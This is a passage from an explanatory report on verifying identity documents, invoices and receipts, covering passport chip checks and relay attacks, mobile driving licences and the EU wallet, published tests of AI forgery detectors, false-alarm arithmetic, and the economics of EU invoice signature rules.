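Like a signed barcode, this check can't detect a copy, because someone can put all the data, including the signature, onto a blank chip. Many passports therefore also hold a private key that never leaves the chip, and the matching public key is among the signed data. The bank sends a random number and the chip signs it. In the toy key from the valve invoice, the private key is 11 and the public key is the pair 3 and 51. If the bank sends 4, the chip multiplies eleven 4s together, divides by 51 and returns the remainder, 13. The bank multiplies three 13s together,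 gets 2,197, divides by 51 and finds a remainder of 4, so the chip must have the private key. A clone that replayed the 13 would fail the next check, because the bank will send a different number.

The bank should do these calculations on its own server, because a forger can alter an app on the customer's phone to report a success. Some passports don't support the clone test, because ICAO makes it optional.

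A genuine chip shows that the passport is real, but not who is holding it. The customer therefore films their face, and software compares it with the photograph from the chip. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with a photographed card, because the issuing country signed the chip's photograph. A fraudster has to look like the real owner or inject a convincing video of them.

### Relay attacks

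A fraudster can pass the clone test with a relay attack, in which their device forwards the bank's random number to a genuine chip somewhere else and sends back the chip's answer. Das and colleagues list this as a weakness of chip checks.

A fraudster could persuade a woman to install a fake parcel-delivery app that asks her to confirm her identity by holding her passport against her phone. The app would then relay messages between the passport's chip and a bank where the fraudster is opening an account in her name. Every signature would be valid, and the bank would see no sign of copying. A passport reader at a border gate could in principle reject answers that take too long, because the chip should be a few centimetres away. That doesn't work over the internet, because even a genuine customer's phone relays the chip's messages to the bank, and delays vary between connections.

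The relay can't change the name or the photograph, so the fraudster still has to pass the face comparison. If the fake app also films the woman's face, the fraudster may have the video needed to pass it. A bank can make this harder by asking for an unpredictable head movement or showing coloured flashes on the customer's screen, though a live relay of the victim's camera could carry those too. These checks don't help when the passport's owner is an accomplice who opens the account and then sells access to it.

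### Asking the licensing authority

American driving licences generally have no chip of this kind, but a bank can still compare the details on one with official records. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents licensing agencies, runs a service that tells a company which of the details it submits, such as name, licence number and birth date, match the issuing state's record. This catches a fake with an invented number, but a fake that combines a real person's details with the forger's photograph can pass because the service does not check the photograph.

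In Britain, a driver can create a code on the licensing agency's website that lets a car-hire company view her driving record once, within 21 days. The company gets the data directly from the agency and can't look up drivers who haven't given it a code.

France has tackled the reuse of copies. Suppose Angela Sample, the customer on the French electricity bill, wants to rent a flat and the landlord asks for a copy of her identity card. She can instead use the government's France Identité app to create what the state calls a single-use proof of identity. She holds her card, which has a chip, against her phone and enters the landlord's name, the reason and an end date. The app then produces a state-certified PDF that the landlord can check on a government website.

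Anyone can copy the PDF, so "single-use" isn't quite accurate. But if a hacker steals it from the landlord's mailbox and sends it to a bank, the bank will see that Angela made it for a landlord and that it has perhaps expired. This works only if the bank reads the document, which doesn't show who sent it.

### Licences that live in a phone

A mobile driving licence is a record signed by the licensing authority, which the holder keeps in an app. A picture of a licence on a phone does not count as one, according to *About Mobile Driver’s Licenses*, a help page from the US government's sign-in service Login.gov. The international standard ISO 18013-5 defines how a phone presents the licence to a reader nearby, and a companion standard extends this to websites. The Maryland MVA's *Acceptance of Maryland Mobile Identification Cards and Mobile Driver Licenses* (2026) says businesses may accept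 the state's version for age and identity checks if they use an authorised reader.

The EU Digital Identity Wallet applies the same idea to more documents. Each member state provides at least one app, which other member states must recognise. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), the wallet will hold identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records.

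Both systems tie the record to one phone, as a copy-protected ticket does, by including the phone's public key in the data that the issuer signs. A copy on another phone won't work because the private key stays in the first phone's protected hardware.

They also allow selective disclosure, which means proving one fact from a document without showing the rest. The issuer hashes each fact together with a separate random number and signs the list of hashes. Without the random numbers, anyone could guess the hidden facts by hashing possible values, as with the hashes in an invoice registry. A birth date would take at most about 36,500 guesses per century.

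### One age check

Suppose Angela buys wine from an online shop that has to confirm she is over 18:

1. The shop asks for the "over 18" entry and sends a random number that it has made for this visit.
2. Angela's phone shows her who is asking and what for, and she approves with her fingerprint.
3. The phone sends the entry "over 18: yes", the issuer's random number for that entry, and the signed list of hashes. It also signs the shop's random number with its private key.
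4. The shop hashes the entry with the issuer's random number and finds the result in the list.
5. The shop verifies the issuer's signature on the list, and then uses the public key in the signed data to check the phone's signature.

| Fact in Angela's wallet | What the shop receives |
|---|---|
| Name: Angela Sample | Only a hash |
| Date of birth | Only a hash |
| Document number | Only a hash |
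| Over 18: yes | The fact itself and its random number |

The issuer has to include a ready-made "over 18" entry. If the phone worked out the answer from the holder's birth date, the shop would have no signed hash to compare it with.

A fake page from an image generator won't pass this check, and neither will a recording of yesterday's, because the shop's random number has changed. The shop still can't tell whether Angela or her 15-year-old son is using the phone, so he will pass if he knows her PIN. A bar can also ask for the photograph and look at the customer, but an online shop would have to compare faces, which requires far more data than selling a bottle of wine justifies.

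The issuer's own check can also fail, as it did with the false COVID certificates. An American state that issues a mobile licence typically compares a selfie with the photograph it has on file, so a forged card doesn't help a fraudster. An injected video of the real driver might fool the check and put a valid licence on the fraudster's phone. The state can cancel that licence, and it can make the signed data expire after a few weeks so that the phone has to fetch a fresh copy. Frequent renewal would also make it easier to replace the signatures if quantum computers threaten them.

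### Where the rollout stands in December 2026

EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, but almost none will meet the deadline. Gatis Ozols, a senior official at the Latvian ministry responsible for the wallet, now expects Latvia's in the first half of 2027, Daily Baltic reported on 2 December. The European Commission is still developing the certification requirements. Germany plans to launch its wallet, called d-you, on 2 January 2027.

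Expectations for the wallet fell over the year. In January, the identity company Signicat thought 12 of the 27 countries were on track, according to Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap* (2026). By May, only three had applied for official approval, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* by RIA, Estonia's information system authority. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) also reported that three had delivered by mid-September. These are probably Denmark, France and Italy, whose national apps people already use, although at last report each was still waiting for formal EU notification. Nevertheless, the wallet was the only one of 42 digital-policy recommendations on which the Council of the EU found "significant progress".

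Acceptance will take longer still. RIA says public services must accept wallets from the end of 2026, and some private companies, such as those in banking, telecommunications and transport, from the end of 2027. Estonia's own wallet is further off, because the authority opened its tender only in May 2026 and expected a contract to take about a year.

In the United States, 21 states and Puerto Rico offer mobile licences, according to Route Fifty's *The mobile driver's license is hitting its tipping point* (2026), up from 18 states in July 2025. States had issued more than five million by July 2025, the OpenID Foundation's *Adoption now and ahead* (2025) reports. That is about 2% of the country's roughly 240 million licensed drivers, though some people may have more than one mobile licence.

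There does not seem to be a national count of businesses that accept mobile driver's licences. Route Fifty says the licences have mostly been useful in airport security lines and for buying beer at "a small handful of venues". *Digital IDs and Mobile Driver's Licenses* (Miller, 2026), a consultancy report, also finds that merchants and government agencies lag behind the states issuing the licences. In June 2025, uptake in Alaska was marginal at best, according to Biometric Update's *American mDL uptake suggests digital ID mass adoption caught in the slow lane*.

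A business with a reader also needs every issuer's public key. AAMVA's *mDL Resources* describes a trust service that supplies the keys from one source, but in July 2026 Iowa became only the twelfth jurisdiction to join. According to AAMVA (2026), the twelve were just over half of the jurisdictions issuing mobile licences. A national retailer therefore has to get the remaining keys elsewhere or turn away some valid licences.

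### Tracking, excessive requests and people without phones

Digital rights groups warn that the EU wallet's safeguards are not ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). In the age check, for example, Angela's phone hid her name from the wine shop but sent the same signed list and public key that it would send to a pharmacy. If the two compared their records, they could tell that one person had visited both, and the wine shop would learn her name if the pharmacy knew it.

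The issuer can reduce this risk by giving her phone thirty versions of the record, each with different random numbers and a different key, and having the phone use each once, so that two shops have nothing to match. The issuer, which made all thirty, could still link her visits if the shops shared their records with it. Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger protection by letting the phone prove that it holds a validly signed record saying "over 18" without sending the signature or the list. Google published code for such proofs in 2025, but checkers' software has to support them.

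The EU law behind the wallet requires it to prevent this sort of tracking, and supporters can fairly reply that today's alternative is worse. A customer who emails a photograph of her identity card reveals her name, birth date and document number to every website that asks, and each keeps a copy. But the wallet is an improvement only where it replaces the photograph. If shops that never asked for proof of identity start to ask because it has become easy, people will reveal more than they do now.

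Selective disclosure doesn't stop a shop from asking for everything, and customers tend to press "approve". The EU therefore requires a company that wants to use the wallet to first declare in a register which data it will request and why, and the law forbids it to ask for more. Each country decides whether to issue the certificates that would let a wallet compare a request with this declaration and warn the user. Without these certificates, somebody has to notice an excessive request and complain. Estonia expects the first version of its register at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

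Face comparison also raises a privacy problem. Data protection advocates argue that a face scan used to identify someone is specially protected data under EU law, Biometric Update reports. Comparing the faces on the customer's own phone would keep the scan private, but a fraudster who controls the phone could fake the result. A bank that wants protection against injection attacks will therefore usually want the video on its own server, which the advocates object to. Comparison on the phone seems the better choice for an age check, where little is at stake, but it is harder to defend for opening a bank account.

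Some people have no suitable phone, or do not want their identity on it. RIA says the wallet is voluntary and Estonians can keep using their ID cards and Mobile-ID. EU law also forbids services from disadvantaging people who decline the wallet. In the United States, the *About Mobile Driver's Licenses* page warns that people may still need the physical card in many places, so for now an American who relies only on a phone is more likely to be turned away. This could change once most customers use wallets and banks have to decide whether to keep staff who can examine a plastic card.

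## How well does software detect forged documents from their content?

Most restaurant receipts carry no signature, and few restaurants would answer an employer's questions about them. A checker with no other evidence has to judge the document itself, and many companies now sell software that does this. In published tests, such software can detect some kinds of forgery almost perfectly, but much of it does no better than chance on the output of some recent image generators, and on edited digital files in particular.

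### What detectors look for

Some detectors search the pixels for traces of an image generator. Many generators work on a small version of the picture and enlarge it at the end. Enlarging creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels that differ from the grain of a camera sensor, and software can learn the difference from examples.

An altered photograph may also show where it was changed. If a bookkeeper pastes a "4" over the first digit of 12,400, the new digit can have harder edges or a different noise pattern than the others. AI editing tools leave fewer seams because they redraw the area around the change, but they can damage parts the forger meant to leave alone. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that replacing a portrait could alter textures across the whole card.

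Genuine identity cards of one type have the same fonts, spacing and field positions, so software can compare a card with the official layout. It can also check whether the characters are well formed. Das and colleagues used AI in 200 attempts to replace text on identity cards. The characters came out right in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese and 6% of the Bengali.

Software can check a document's arithmetic without examining its pixels. The Italian version of the valve invoice includes 2,236 euros of VAT, so a bookkeeper who changes only the total to 42,400 leaves a VAT figure that is far too low. A one-line rule can catch this. In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), language models write such rules as Python code for an existing verification system, and the researchers test the rules on forgeries the models have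 not seen.

Finally, a file's metadata can record which program made it and when. Vinogradov describes traces of ordinary image-editing software in sample pictures from VerifTools, an underground seller of fake identity documents. But a screenshot doesn't keep this metadata, and an honest person may have used the same software to crop a photograph.

### Nine detectors on 27,000 AI-made documents

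*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AIGDoc, a test set with 27,000 synthetic images from 13 generation methods, sorted into 17 groups. In some groups the generator drew the whole document, and in others it changed a key detail on a genuine one, such as an amount or a date. Each group has as many genuine images as synthetic ones, so guessing would score 50%.

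The researchers tested nine existing detectors, and the best, PROBE, averaged 70.2%. A model they trained themselves averaged 85.3%. They trained it on 46,000 photographs of documents and a copy of each, made by running the photograph through the part of an image generator that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Each copy shows the same document as the original, so the model has to use the generator's traces to tell them apart.

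The table gives the share of images that each classified correctly in some of the groups.

| Test group | Nine existing detectors | Document-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by Seedream 4.5 | 50–99.5% | 95.7% |
| Drawn by GPT-Image-2 | 47–74% | 83.9% |
| Drawn by Nano-Banana-2 | 46–66% | 60.5% |
| Photograph edited with FLUX.1-Kontext | 50–55% | 93.5% |
| Photograph edited with Nano-Banana-2 | 45–55% | 60.6% |
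| Born-digital page edited with Qwen-Image-Edit | 8–50% | 65.6% |
| Born-digital page edited with Nano-Banana-2 | 18–51% | 50.0% |

Accuracy varies widely with the tool the forger uses, which the averages don't show. PROBE correctly classified 99.5% of the images in the Seedream group but only 51.2% of those in the GPT-Image-2 group, where eight of the nine detectors scored between 47% and 51%. A clerk checking a receipt doesn't know which generator made it, and a forger can try several.

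Born-digital pages were the hardest, and some detectors scored far below 50%, which means they were systematically wrong. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of suspicion scores, PROBE rated practically every page edited by Nano-Banana-2 as less suspicious than the genuine pages. The document-trained model made the same mistake in about 87% of comparisons. The likely reason is that these detectors learned what a genuine image looks like from photographs. A clean digital page has no camera grain, and the generator's redrawn copy may look more like a photograph than the original does. The valve invoice belongs to this group because it reaches the factory as a clean PDF.

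Software built for older kinds of forgery does not reliably detect AI edits. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) tested detectors on financial documents partly redrawn with AI. It measured the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine document, so guessing would yield 0.5. DocTamper, a detector for altered text, scored 0.563, down from 0.98 on its own test images. TruFor, a general detector of edited photographs, scored 0.751, and the general-purpose model GPT-4o scored 0.509.

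### Where the evidence is on a page

Much of a document is blank paper, where a generator has little chance to make mistakes. Fu and colleagues compared 545 photographed documents with AI-made copies and found that the differences clustered around characters, table lines and stamps. Many detectors examine only a square from the centre of the image, and that square may be mostly blank.

The researchers then tested the detectors on regions with different amounts of text, setting each detector to wrongly flag 5% of the genuine regions. One detector, DDA, caught 45% of the fakes from blank areas and 63% from the areas with the most text. Their own model, before any training on documents, raised its average on AIGDoc from 69.5% to 79.1% when it was pointed at the densest text.

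Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) had reported the opposite three months earlier in *TextFake*. They tested 14 detectors and three general-purpose AI models on 20,000 text-rich images, four-fifths of them screenshots, in 28 languages. None exceeded 80% accuracy, and most did worse on images with more text, a pattern the paper calls the "Text Density Curse".

Fu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the threshold, the score above which a detector calls an image fake. Dense text lowers the scores of both genuine and fake images. To keep false alarms at 5%, PROBE's threshold had to fall from 0.62 on blank areas to 0.10 on dense text. A detector that keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 therefore misses many fakes in dense text, even though those fakes still tend to score higher than genuine images. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, four of their five detectors caught fewer fakes as the amount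 of text increased.

The mix of images may also explain part of the curse. In the TextFake test, the detector Gram-Net recognised 97.3% of genuine images but only 9.6% of fakes. If nine in ten of the images with the least text were genuine, Gram-Net would score 88.5% on them, close to its measured 88.6%. The same assumption gives scores within a percentage point of those measured for the detectors ResNet50 and CNNDetection and for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. This is only an inference from published averages, but it suggests that images with little text may have been easier to classify because a larger share of them were real.

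Fake text-rich images are still harder to detect than fake ordinary pictures. Most detectors in the TextFake study caught 10–35% of text-rich fakes and 40–95% of fake natural scenes, all made with GPT-Image-2. Fu and colleagues also found that detectors did worse on documents than on photographs. The results are consistent with each other if documents contain less evidence of forgery than photographs do, and the text is the best place to look for it.

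### Compression and correct sums

A detector may also depend on details that are lost before a document is checked. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on about 12,000 images, including receipts, tables and posters. Half of the images came from GPT-Image-2. The most accurate detector, NPR, which examines neighbouring pixels, was right 89% of the time, but it caught almost none of the fakes after ordinary JPEG compression. The generated images were PNG files and some of the genuine ones were JPEGs, so NPR may have been recognising the file format as well as the generator. An expense app that compresses uploads would remove both clues.

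General-purpose AI models can both read a document and inspect its pixels. In the same study, Qwen3.5-27B correctly classified 90% of the receipts but only 48% of the tables, and it caught 7% of the fake tables.

Checking the arithmetic may help detect forged receipts. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models on 935 generated receipts and 300 real ones. The main giveaway was that the figures on the generated receipts often did not add up. The researchers had asked a language model for receipts with correct totals, but the image generator, GPT-Image-1, introduced errors when it drew them. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.975 on F1, a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are right. Grok 4 caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged 90.3% of the real receipts, and LLaMA 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes.

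Arithmetic errors are probably becoming a less useful clue. Newer generators copy text much more faithfully, so a forger who supplies correct sums is more likely to get a receipt that shows them correctly. The check is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and some forgers are careless, but correct sums are weak evidence that a receipt is genuine.

### Identity cards

Forgery detectors for identity documents are normally judged by two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of forgeries that a detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), or false-positive rate, is the share of genuine documents that it rejects. Lowering one usually raises the other, so neither is very informative without the other.

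In their July 2026 survey, Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available models on cards that were new to all of them. They used AI to fill in card templates with new faces and details, printed 140 fakes on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They also included 136 images of genuine cards. At their default settings, the models missed between 24% and 37% of the fake images. The survey's summary describes these conditions as "security-oriented", but when the researchers adjusted each model to miss only 1% of the fakes, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards.

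Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the fewest fakes at the default setting (24%) but rejected 18% of the genuine cards. GPT-5 Mini rejected none of the genuine cards but missed 37% of the fakes. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, and the sample of 140 cards is small. Still, these error rates are too high for a bank to let any of these models decide alone.

Detectors do far better on kinds of card they have been adapted to. In one study that the survey describes, researchers adapted a detector to four Latin American countries using real cards from 50 people per country. On average, it accepted about 3.1% of copies and rejected about 3.1% of real cards. That test covered only printed copies and pictures on screens, which leave physical traces such as ink patterns. In a 2025 competition with 26 teams, no team's software reliably found small text fields that a forger had altered and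 carefully blended into the background.

Vinogradov's January 2026 paper is more reassuring. In its tests, generators including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana produced cards that looked plausible at first glance but failed a specialist's inspection. The text was often garbled, fine security patterns became smooth, and portraits lacked the texture of laser engraving. Vinogradov concluded that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries that could pass a forensic examination. However, the paper doesn't include counts of successes or failures, and its results rely on an expert judging images already known to be fake.

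GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2 have appeared since. GPT-Image-2 renders readable text in a regular layout, so garbled words are no longer a dependable clue, at least in English. Nobody seems to have repeated the inspection of engraving and microprint with these generators, and both may well still be hard to imitate. But a bank usually sees a phone photograph, and Vinogradov warns that blur, compression and poor light hide the details an expert needs. The paper's remedies include requiring high resolution and asking for a short video of the customer tilting the card, though an injected video might defeat that too.

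### Can people do better?

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 members of the public on genuine and AI-made versions of pictures that people submit in disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only about half the time on images from the two best generators. They also judged genuine receipts to be synthetic 51.3% of the time. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a similar result for documents edited with GPT-Image-2, where participants identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time.

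People who are not looking for fakes make the opposite mistake and accept them. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, hired three people who had reviewed loan applications and gave each a set of 42 to 47 bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents had replaced the names, addresses and identifying numbers inside genuine PDFs while keeping the fonts, layout and amounts. The reviewers, who didn't know this, cleared the file in 115 of 132 judgements.

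Only 14 judgements cited real evidence of forgery, always a mismatched number, such as two different account numbers on one statement. Reviewers also said some statements looked edited, but the originals had the same features. The study comes from Scam.ai, a fraud-detection vendor. It involved three freelancers and no genuine documents, so it can't give a general success rate or a false-alarm rate.

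The results suggest leaving comparisons between files to software. On files whose numbers conflicted only with another file in the set, reviewers raised a valid concern in 5 of 78 judgements. Software can quickly compare every account number in 47 files. No image generator had drawn anything in these PDFs, so a detector that searches for generated pixels would have found nothing.

### Why most alarms are wrong

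As with payee checks, most of a detector's alarms are false when forgeries are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 documents, of which 100 are AI forgeries, and checks them with DDA. In Fu and colleagues' pilot, DDA caught 59% of fake documents when set to flag 5% of genuine ones. At those rates, it would catch 59 of the forgeries and flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine documents. Only 59 of the 554 alarms, or about 11%, would be correct.

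If a clerk spends ten minutes on each alarm, and that time costs seven euros in wages, as assumed earlier for a phone call to an issuer, the company pays about 3,900 euros to find 59 forgeries, or 66 euros each. The AI fakes that AppZen caught averaged about $100, so checking alarms barely pays for itself on lunch receipts, but it would easily do so on invoices. If only one document in 1,000 is forged, which would fit AppZen's remark that fakes are rare, about 1% of the alarms point to real forgeries.

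The 59% figure comes from a single pilot, but a better detector would still raise many false alarms. One that missed 3.1% of forgeries and flagged 3.1% of genuine documents, like the detector for Latin American cards, would catch 97 forgeries and raise 307 false alarms, so three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. For at least half its alarms to be right, a detector that catches 59% of forgeries would have to flag no more than about 0.6% of genuine documents.

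Some general-purpose models might come close to that. The four that Tan and colleagues tested flagged none of 200 genuine pictures, though 200 pictures are too few to show a false-positive rate below 0.6%. They caught, on average, only 5.9% of the images from the strongest generator. Still, a company with few forgeries may be better off with a detector that misses many of them than with one that often flags honest employees' documents.

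### What commercial detectors can add

Companies that sell detectors have data that academics lack. Privacy law makes it hard to publish pictures of genuine identity documents, and only one of the public collections that Das and colleagues list contains material from real documents. In two competitions on fake identity cards, detectors trained on large private collections clearly beat those trained only on public data. Academic tests therefore probably understate what the best commercial products can do.

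A company that serves many customers can also notice repetition across their documents. Das and colleagues describe a study that grouped 20,448 Canadian identity cards by similarity and exposed 276 physical forgeries, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. The model had been trained only on American cards. It found the forgeries by comparing the cards with one another, which a bank looking at one applicant can't do. Inscribe, which sells software for detecting document fraud, says it looks for such patterns across its customers' documents and combines them with checks on pixels, metadata and logic.

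Checking receipts against company card payments can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that none of the 59 forged receipts that DDA caught matches a payment, and that 5% of genuine receipts also lack a match because the employee paid in cash. If DDA is no more likely to flag cash receipts than other genuine ones, the clerk can set aside all but about 25 of the 495 false alarms. That leaves her about 84 receipts to investigate, 70% of them forged. But the card records alone would have ruled out 95% of the genuine receipts, so the detector mainly helps her decide which unmatched receipts to examine first.

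A person can also be a useful second check, because in Tan and colleagues' study people and AI models mostly erred on different images. The four models tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model would add less. Veryfi, which sells software for reading receipts and says its model learned from millions of real receipts and invoices, advertises the absence of human review as an advantage. Skipping review saves time, but it leaves nobody to correct a false alarm about an honest employee.

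Independent evaluations of commercial forgery detectors are hard to find, and a vendor's accuracy figure is of little use without the false-positive rate and the generators used in the test. A buyer can estimate the false-positive rate by running the software on 2,000 of its own old receipts that match card payments and counting the alarms. A rate of 5% would produce about 100 alarms, and a rate of 0.6% about 12. To measure how many forgeries the software catches, the buyer would also need fakes from current generators, compressed the way its expense app compresses them.

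## Why do so few documents carry a signal that can be checked?

Most receipts and invoices carry no signature and appear in no register that a checker can consult, which is the main reason software has to judge them by their content. Tickets and passports can usually be checked in one of these ways. The technology is much the same, and the difference is largely due to who loses money to a fake. A transport company that signs its tickets also employs the inspectors, and a government that signs passports also runs the border gates, so each pays for the signature and avoids the loss. The issuer of an invoice or receipt would pay for a signature that benefits somebody else.

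The Deutschlandticket was a partial exception, because public budgets covered the transport companies' losses.

### Who pays and who gains

Suppose the factory buys from 200 suppliers, and once in five years it pays a 12,400-euro invoice into a criminal's account. That costs it 2,480 euros a year on average. Each supplier has 50 customers and could seal its invoices with a certificate that costs 300 euros a year, or six euros per customer. The factory's share for all 200 suppliers would be 1,200 euros a year, less than half its expected loss. If the seals prevented this fraud, they would be worth buying for suppliers and customers taken together. But each supplier would pay the 300 euros itself, while most of the benefit would go to its customers.

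The supplier has some interest in preventing the fraud, because a customer who has paid a criminal may be slow to pay again. But the factory has a cheaper way to prevent it than asking 200 companies to buy certificates. If 20 suppliers change their bank account in a year and a clerk phones each of them, at seven euros a call, the factory spends 140 euros. It then has little reason to demand seals.

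The invented price of 300 euros is at the low end of real prices. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says a certificate for signing a publisher's identity into a C2PA record costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. It expects most of the expense to come from fitting the signing software into daily work.

Small firms save much less from electronic invoicing than large ones. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2020), a review of the EU's invoicing rules, estimates that a firm saves about 3.20 euros in staff time, printing and postage each time it emails an invoice instead of posting it. A firm would have to email 94 invoices a year to cover a 300-euro signing certificate, and it would save the same amount per invoice by emailing unsigned PDFs, which need no certificate. According to the evaluation, a 2010 change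 in the rules saved the average small firm about 110 euros in total over four years, while large firms saved about 120,000 euros each per year.

A restaurant has even less reason to sign its receipts, since it loses nothing when another company's employee invents a lunch there. A lender who advances money on the valve invoice would most like the factory to sign a confirmation that the valves arrived, but the factory has little to gain by signing, and doing so would make the bill somewhat harder to dispute later.

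### Who can insist on a signal

Signals have spread fastest where someone with power over the issuers had their own reason to want them. To collect tax, Italy made suppliers use its invoice system and Austria made shops sign their receipts. As a side effect, Austrian employers can check their employees' lunch receipts. Ticketmaster could impose changing barcodes because it controlled the sale of the tickets.

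Large manufacturers, above all carmakers, have similar power over their suppliers. Some require self-billing, in which the customer writes the invoice for the supplier, so that every invoice is in a single format that their software can usually process. Self-billing also protects against forged invoices, because a factory that writes the valve invoice from its own order and delivery records has no reason to accept one that arrives by email. A criminal could still persuade a clerk to change the supplier's account number in the factory's files.

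According to the European Commission's evaluation, small firms took up electronic invoicing mainly under pressure from large trading partners, such as multinationals that had automated their purchasing and told their partners to follow. The evaluation gives nearly as much weight to rules in some countries that require companies to invoice public bodies electronically.

Voluntary schemes have had lower uptake than mandatory ones. Only a small minority of American drivers have a mobile licence. In 2017, about 11% of the EU's 18 billion invoices were structured data files that software could process directly, and some of those went to governments that required them.

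### The EU's signature rule

Legal requirements fail when issuers have an easier alternative, as the EU's first rules on electronic invoices show. *Council Directive 2001/115/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2001) set common rules for VAT invoices, which member states had to adopt by the start of 2004. It was partly meant to let tax authorities maintain their controls as trade moved online.

Under the directive, every country had to accept an electronic invoice if one of two technologies guaranteed its origin and content. One was an advanced electronic signature, which identifies the signer and exposes later changes. The other was electronic data interchange (EDI), in which two companies' computers exchange structured messages under an agreement. Countries could also accept other methods and add conditions. Germany required a qualified signature, the strictest kind, according to DIN Media's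 *Qualified electronic signature*.

Paper invoices needed no such protection, so most suppliers avoided the requirement by sending paper. About 5% of invoices between European businesses were electronic by 2009, according to the European Commission's *Reaping the benefits of electronic invoicing for Europe* (2010). Among large firms, 42% sent or received at least some electronic invoices, compared with 22% of small and medium-sized firms. EDI suited multinationals but was often impractical for small suppliers, and signatures that satisfied one country's law caused problems in another.

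*The technological developments in the field of e-invoicing* (2009) gives the Commission's reasons for abandoning the rule. The Commission had found no technology that suited both large and small businesses and had every tax authority's support, and it expected none within the next few years. The options left to member states had also produced a mixture of national rules that made a single EU-wide invoicing system difficult and costly. The Commission considered keeping signatures and EDI without the troublesome national options, as well as a model agreement between trading partners, but it preferred to treat paper and electronic invoices alike.

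The Commission mainly argued that businesses had never relied on signatures to trust paper invoices. They compare the invoice with the purchase order, the delivery note and the payment, and the Commission saw no reason why an emailed invoice should need more. This comparison would expose several of the frauds on the valve invoice. The order would show that the bookkeeper had changed 12,400 to 42,400, and an invented supplier would have no matching delivery. But orders and delivery notes don't usually give a bank account, so the comparison may not expose a criminal who changes only the account number.

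The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive amending Directive 2006/112/EC* (2009) also cites estimated savings of up to 18 billion euros if all invoices were electronic, but adds that a realistic figure would be lower. David Casa, the European Parliament's rapporteur, reported that fraud had not increased in countries that already treated paper and electronic invoices alike, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want paper and electronic invoices to have equal treatment* (2010).

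### After the signature rule ended

The EU's *Council Directive 2010/45/EU* (2010), which has applied since January 2013, lets each business decide how to ensure that an invoice is authentic and unaltered. It accepts "any business controls which create a reliable audit trail" between the invoice and the goods. Signatures and electronic data interchange (EDI) are now only examples of what a business may use.

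Countries quickly loosened their rules on electronic invoices. The European Commission's evaluation classed 17 countries as strict or very strict before the change and none afterwards. By 2017, about 5 billion of 18 billion invoices, or 28%, were electronic. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5% from 2009, because the two come from different studies and may not count the same invoices. The Commission attributes to the directive itself a 30% increase in take-up in the countries that loosened their rules most, and a 15% increase in those that loosened them moderately.

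Of the 5 billion invoices, 3 billion were unstructured, mostly PDFs attached to emails. The directive therefore got rid of paper, but much of the growth was in invoices that normally carry no evidence of their origin. Savings were only about 540 million euros in 2017, because most of the hoped-for 18 billion depended on software processing the invoices automatically.

The evaluation found no considerable effect on the number of tax inspections or on the VAT irregularities they uncovered. This supports the Commission's view that signatures had done little against tax fraud, where the invoice often does come from the company named on it. It is much weaker evidence about diverted payments, which VAT statistics do not record. The evaluation also ended in mid-2018, before AI could generate a supporting delivery note in seconds.

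The EU has since returned to imposing requirements, in a different form. Its governments collected an estimated 93 billion euros less VAT in 2020 than they were legally owed, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2025/516* (2025). The directive requires structured invoices for cross-border sales from 2030. It also changes the definition of an electronic invoice so that an ordinary PDF no longer counts, according to Accountancy Europe's *VAT and the Digital Age Factsheet* (2025). Buyers will generally lose the right to refuse a structured invoice.

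The new directive also gives buyers a reason to insist on invoices in the required format, because a country may refuse to let a business deduct VAT without one. On the Italian version of the valve invoice, that would put 2,236 euros of the factory's own money at risk, a stronger motive than the possibility of fraud. But the format is not a signature. Suppliers will have to report their bank details, which could expose a changed account number, though the directive provides those details to tax authorities for tracing payments and does not promise buyers access.

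### Foreign issuers

A signal that works in one country can be useless in another. In 2010 the European Commission counted more than 400 companies selling electronic invoicing services, mostly within their home markets, and blamed differing signature laws for slowing cross-border use. If the valve supplier were in Lisbon and sold to Berlin and Prague, it might have needed a different method for each customer under the old rules, or it could have sent paper invoices instead.

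After the signature rule ended, the share of firms issuing at least some electronic invoices for their sales to other EU countries rose from 27% in 2014 to 72% in 2018, among firms that made such sales. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, but it is consistent with the signature laws having been an obstacle.

Countries then created new differences through their tax reporting rules. According to the 2025 directive, companies have to adapt their accounting software to each country's requirements. Signed barcodes have the same problem, since France, Germany and the passport authorities each have their own specifications.

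A factory that refuses every invoice without a national signal will turn away honest foreign suppliers. If it exempts foreign suppliers, a forger can pose as one.

### Signatures that nobody checks

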